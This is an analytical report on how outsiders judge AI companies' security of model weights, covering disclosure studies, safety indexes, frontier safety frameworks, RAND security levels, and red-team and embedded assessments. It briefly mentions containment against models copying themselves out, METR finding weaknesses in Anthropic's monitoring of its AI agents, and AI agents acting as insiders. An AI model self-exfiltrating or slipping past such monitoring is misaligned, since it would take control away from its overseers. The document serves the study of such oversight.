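Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed in 76 per cent of cases. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The companies averaged 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent on securing model weights, their lowest average for any commitment. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on weight security. The six largest developers in the study did better than the rest, but none earned all three points.

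| | Cybersecurity for weights | Insider-threat programme | Limited access to weights | Score on all 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

The paper also gives a second average for weight security, 22.9 per cent. The two averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has all three points in the paper's tables but none in its text. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points with Palantir's three and 8 without them, and weight security ranks last either way.

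The scores somewhat exaggerate the gap between the best and worst commitments. The companies averaged 92 per cent for marking AI-made images and sound, but Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that make neither. The eight that make them averaged 84 per cent.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, so the company may still have had the control. Google got a zero for its insider-threat programme, yet one of its investigators had questioned Linwei Ding about his uploads a year before the study's cut-off date. OpenAI also got a zero, although it was advertising for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024.

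Earning a point is also weak evidence of good security. Anthropic earned its point on insiders because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-risk programme. It did not earn the point on access because the same policy described tools for managing access without stating that they restricted who could reach the weights. Adding that statement would have raised Anthropic's score without making the weights safer.

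Some of the zero scores matter less because several signatories largely do not develop models. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking those companies to protect weights. Meta's score is harder to excuse because it had unreleased models to protect, even though it was publishing the weights of its leading Llama models at the time.

The researchers accept that a company may have security reasons for silence, but argue that since at least one company met each of the three indicators, the others could probably say more without harm. This is convincing for basic facts, since a spy gains nothing from learning that a developer has an insider-threat programme, but less so for the questions a reader would ask next, such as which employees can open the weights without a colleague's approval.

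When other people repeat a disclosure score, it can easily turn into a claim about conduct. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had shown the "lowest commitment" to weight security and the highest to measures such as watermarking. Those are the worst and best results in the study of the White House pledges, but that study measured how much the companies had published.

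### Why the AI Safety Index has no security grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known ranking of AI companies on safety. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

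The index has 37 indicators, and none is specifically about weight theft, building security or staff vetting. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights because they rarely publish it. Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F are therefore not security grades, and they do not show that xAI's models are easier to steal.

A few indicators come close to the subject, one on the monitoring of AI models that a company uses internally and three on whistleblowing. The institute called the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bans criticism of the company. Such enforcement could discourage an engineer from reporting a security failure. Another indicator tracks whether a company has filed a report under the G7 code, so a developer can get credit for answers the OECD has not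 verified.

The experts also graded the companies' safety frameworks, which explain how developers will handle dangerous models. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These 2026 grades combine protection against theft with many other subjects, so they can't be used to grade security alone.

The framework grades draw on indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a non-profit that also publishes its own ratings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

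SaferAI scores security under risk treatment, a category that includes "containment measures" against theft and against models copying themselves out, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model is safe. The median score in this category was 21 per cent. A company that combined the best risk-treatment promises of all twelve companies would have scored 54 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues looked for written commitments and did not judge whether companies kept them. Their ratings are therefore useful for comparing promises but a poor guide to whether an engineer could steal a model. Ratings from different indexes are not independent, because they rely on many of the same public documents. If a company leaves its insider-threat programme out of those documents, none of the ratings will reflect it.

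### What four frameworks promise

Of the four developers below, only Google DeepMind tied its promises to RAND's levels. The table describes the frameworks as they stood in 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that all four companies have since been publishing and updating fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so some details may have changed.

| Framework | Security promise at each threshold | Uses RAND's levels |
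|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | About SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or manipulation; SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research; SL4 for models that could automate it | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company's own "High" standard for models with High capability; at Critical capability, a halt to development until it has defined a stricter standard | No |
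| Meta, February 2025 | For high-risk models, access for a core research team and protection against hacking and theft; for critical-risk models, access for a few experts, protection as far as is feasible and commercially practicable, and a halt to development | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | One standard for its critical model information, meant to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state | No |

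Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to check because RAND published lists of measures for each security level. It is also less demanding than it may appear. It assigns SL2 to a model that could greatly help someone build a biological weapon, but RAND did not include insiders among the attackers SL2 should stop, so a bribed engineer could defeat that protection. Google DeepMind also presented its levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did.

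xAI's promise is more ambitious on paper, since a motivated criminal group is roughly what SL3 should stop. But xAI did not raise the standard for more dangerous models, and without a list of measures an outsider cannot tell what would count as meeting it.

Meta's qualification about commercial practicability oddly applies only at the higher of the two risk levels, where a theft would do the most harm. OpenAI listed the kinds of control its High standard involves, including least privilege and outside audits, but did not say how capable an attacker those controls should withstand. For their most dangerous category, OpenAI and Meta relied on halting development, which would stop a model from improving but would not protect weights that already existed.

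According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so this wording has legal force. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. A prosecutor could more easily enforce a commitment to SL3 than one to "appropriate" protection.

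### The report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below SL3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

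Brianna Rosen, a former member of the White House's National Security Council who has examined both companies' security, supported the rating on the record. Rosen told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is well below what a company needs against a state like China. Rosen said that to improve, they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can reach. Mehta notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow model development. Rosen also wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

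Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

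Anthropic's objection has some merit, because SL3 depends on details that a reviewer outside the company can only estimate, such as how many people can copy the weights and how much data can leave. But such a reviewer could just as easily overrate a company as underrate it. The rating also fits Anthropic's own account, since SL3 should stop insiders and Anthropic's standard does not claim to stop those closest to the weights. OpenAI has made no comparable admission, so the case against it depends more on Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

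For insider threats, the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 could be large. A company might have every SL3 measure against criminal hackers but let forty engineers copy the weights without a second person's approval. It would have most of the SL3 measures, but an outsider could get the weights by bribing one engineer. Faisal describes level 3 as enough to keep out crime syndicates and other groups without state backing, but omits the insiders that RAND includes at the same level.

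The assessments remain unpublished, so readers do not know which SL3 measures were missing, when the reviewers did their work, what evidence they used, or whether they considered offices and rented data centres as well as networks. They also do not know whether each rating describes the company's average site or its weakest one, which a thief would target.

Lisa Thiergart thought in May 2025 that most frontier developers were moving towards SL3, so if the rating is right, progress has been slow.

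### Three ways to check a company's security

Outsiders can judge a company's security by reading what it publishes, relying on a reviewer who keeps the details secret, or having someone test its defenses by attacking them. Each method provides a different kind of evidence and has drawbacks.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves uncertain | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
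| Public disclosure | That the company made a particular claim | Whether the claim is true | Little from a list of controls, a great deal from a list of exceptions |
| Confidential review | To the reviewer, that controls exist and work in the cases examined | For everyone else, whether the reviewer was thorough and independent | Little from the overall result, but the full report is a guide to the weak points |
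| Red-team attack | That a way in existed, if the attack succeeds | Whether a better attacker would succeed where the testers failed | Little, if the company repairs the flaw before anyone publishes it |

Public disclosure is most useful when it is specific. If a company states that nobody can copy its weights without two approvals, an employee who has copied them alone can prove it wrong. But a company can publish a rule and hide the exemptions, as Anthropic did with the caveats to its controls.

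Confidential reviewers can see the exemptions, count accounts, read logs and watch a guard turn someone away, but the public has to trust their conclusions. For example, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reported that the full version of a 2025 report on data centres had circulated in the White House, while the public would get a redacted one. The report warned that thieves could steal models from today's leading AI data centres, and that relatively cheap attacks could disable those sites for months. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote it, told the magazine that operators might be unable to upgrade dozens of sites to the necessary level.

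Readers of the redacted version could not test that claim against the evidence, as an official with the full report could, even though the claim might affect billions of dollars of construction. The full report also needs protection, because a spy who stole it would have the reviewers' findings without doing the work.

Who pays the reviewer also matters. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies whether their outside evaluators had financial or governance ties to them or depended on them commercially. The questions were about model evaluators, but they apply equally to a security firm that hopes to be hired again.

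A successful attack is the hardest evidence to dispute. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three Hacktron intruders got into OpenAI using a competitor's model. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, says the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Three people are far fewer than the ten in RAND's example of an OC3 operation, although RAND chose that number in 2024, before AI models could do so much of the hacking. The break-in proves that a small team could get in, but not that it could have copied the weights, which OpenAI says it keeps separately from most of its code.

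A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose ten equally skilled teams try to steal a test file and all ten fail. If each attempt had a 26 per cent chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The company could therefore reasonably conclude that such a team's chance is probably below about a quarter, but that limit offers little reassurance when the real target is worth billions of dollars. The test would also provide almost no evidence about the threat from an intelligence service with hundreds of specialists and unknown software flaws. Hired testers also cannot legally threaten an engineer's family, so they are least able to imitate the most serious insider attacks realistically.

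The best arrangement would combine the second and third methods. An outside reviewer with full access could choose the targets for a red team, watch the attack, and publish the date, the sites tested, the kind of attacker imitated and whether the testers got the file. A thief would learn very little from these details. The Financial Times gave its readers only the reported level, without the dates or scope needed to judge it.

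### What the embedded assessors examine

Two recent arrangements could provide some of this access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

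These assessors probably do not focus on protection against theft. All four organisations specialise in what AI models can do, how they behave or how they work internally, which requires different skills from testing door locks, investigating employees or breaking into networks. OpenAI's assessors also work within agreed limits. Such an arrangement could cover security, but having assessors in the building does not show that anyone has tested it.

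The overlap is greatest when the insider is an AI agent. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. Someone with an employee's access might also notice how many colleagues can request the weights, or how quickly they approve each other's requests.

Publishing such an observation would be harder. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A security weakness is one of the few things both companies would have good reason to keep out of a report, at least until they had fixed it. The assessors also need vetting and access limits, since a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit one of them instead of an engineer.
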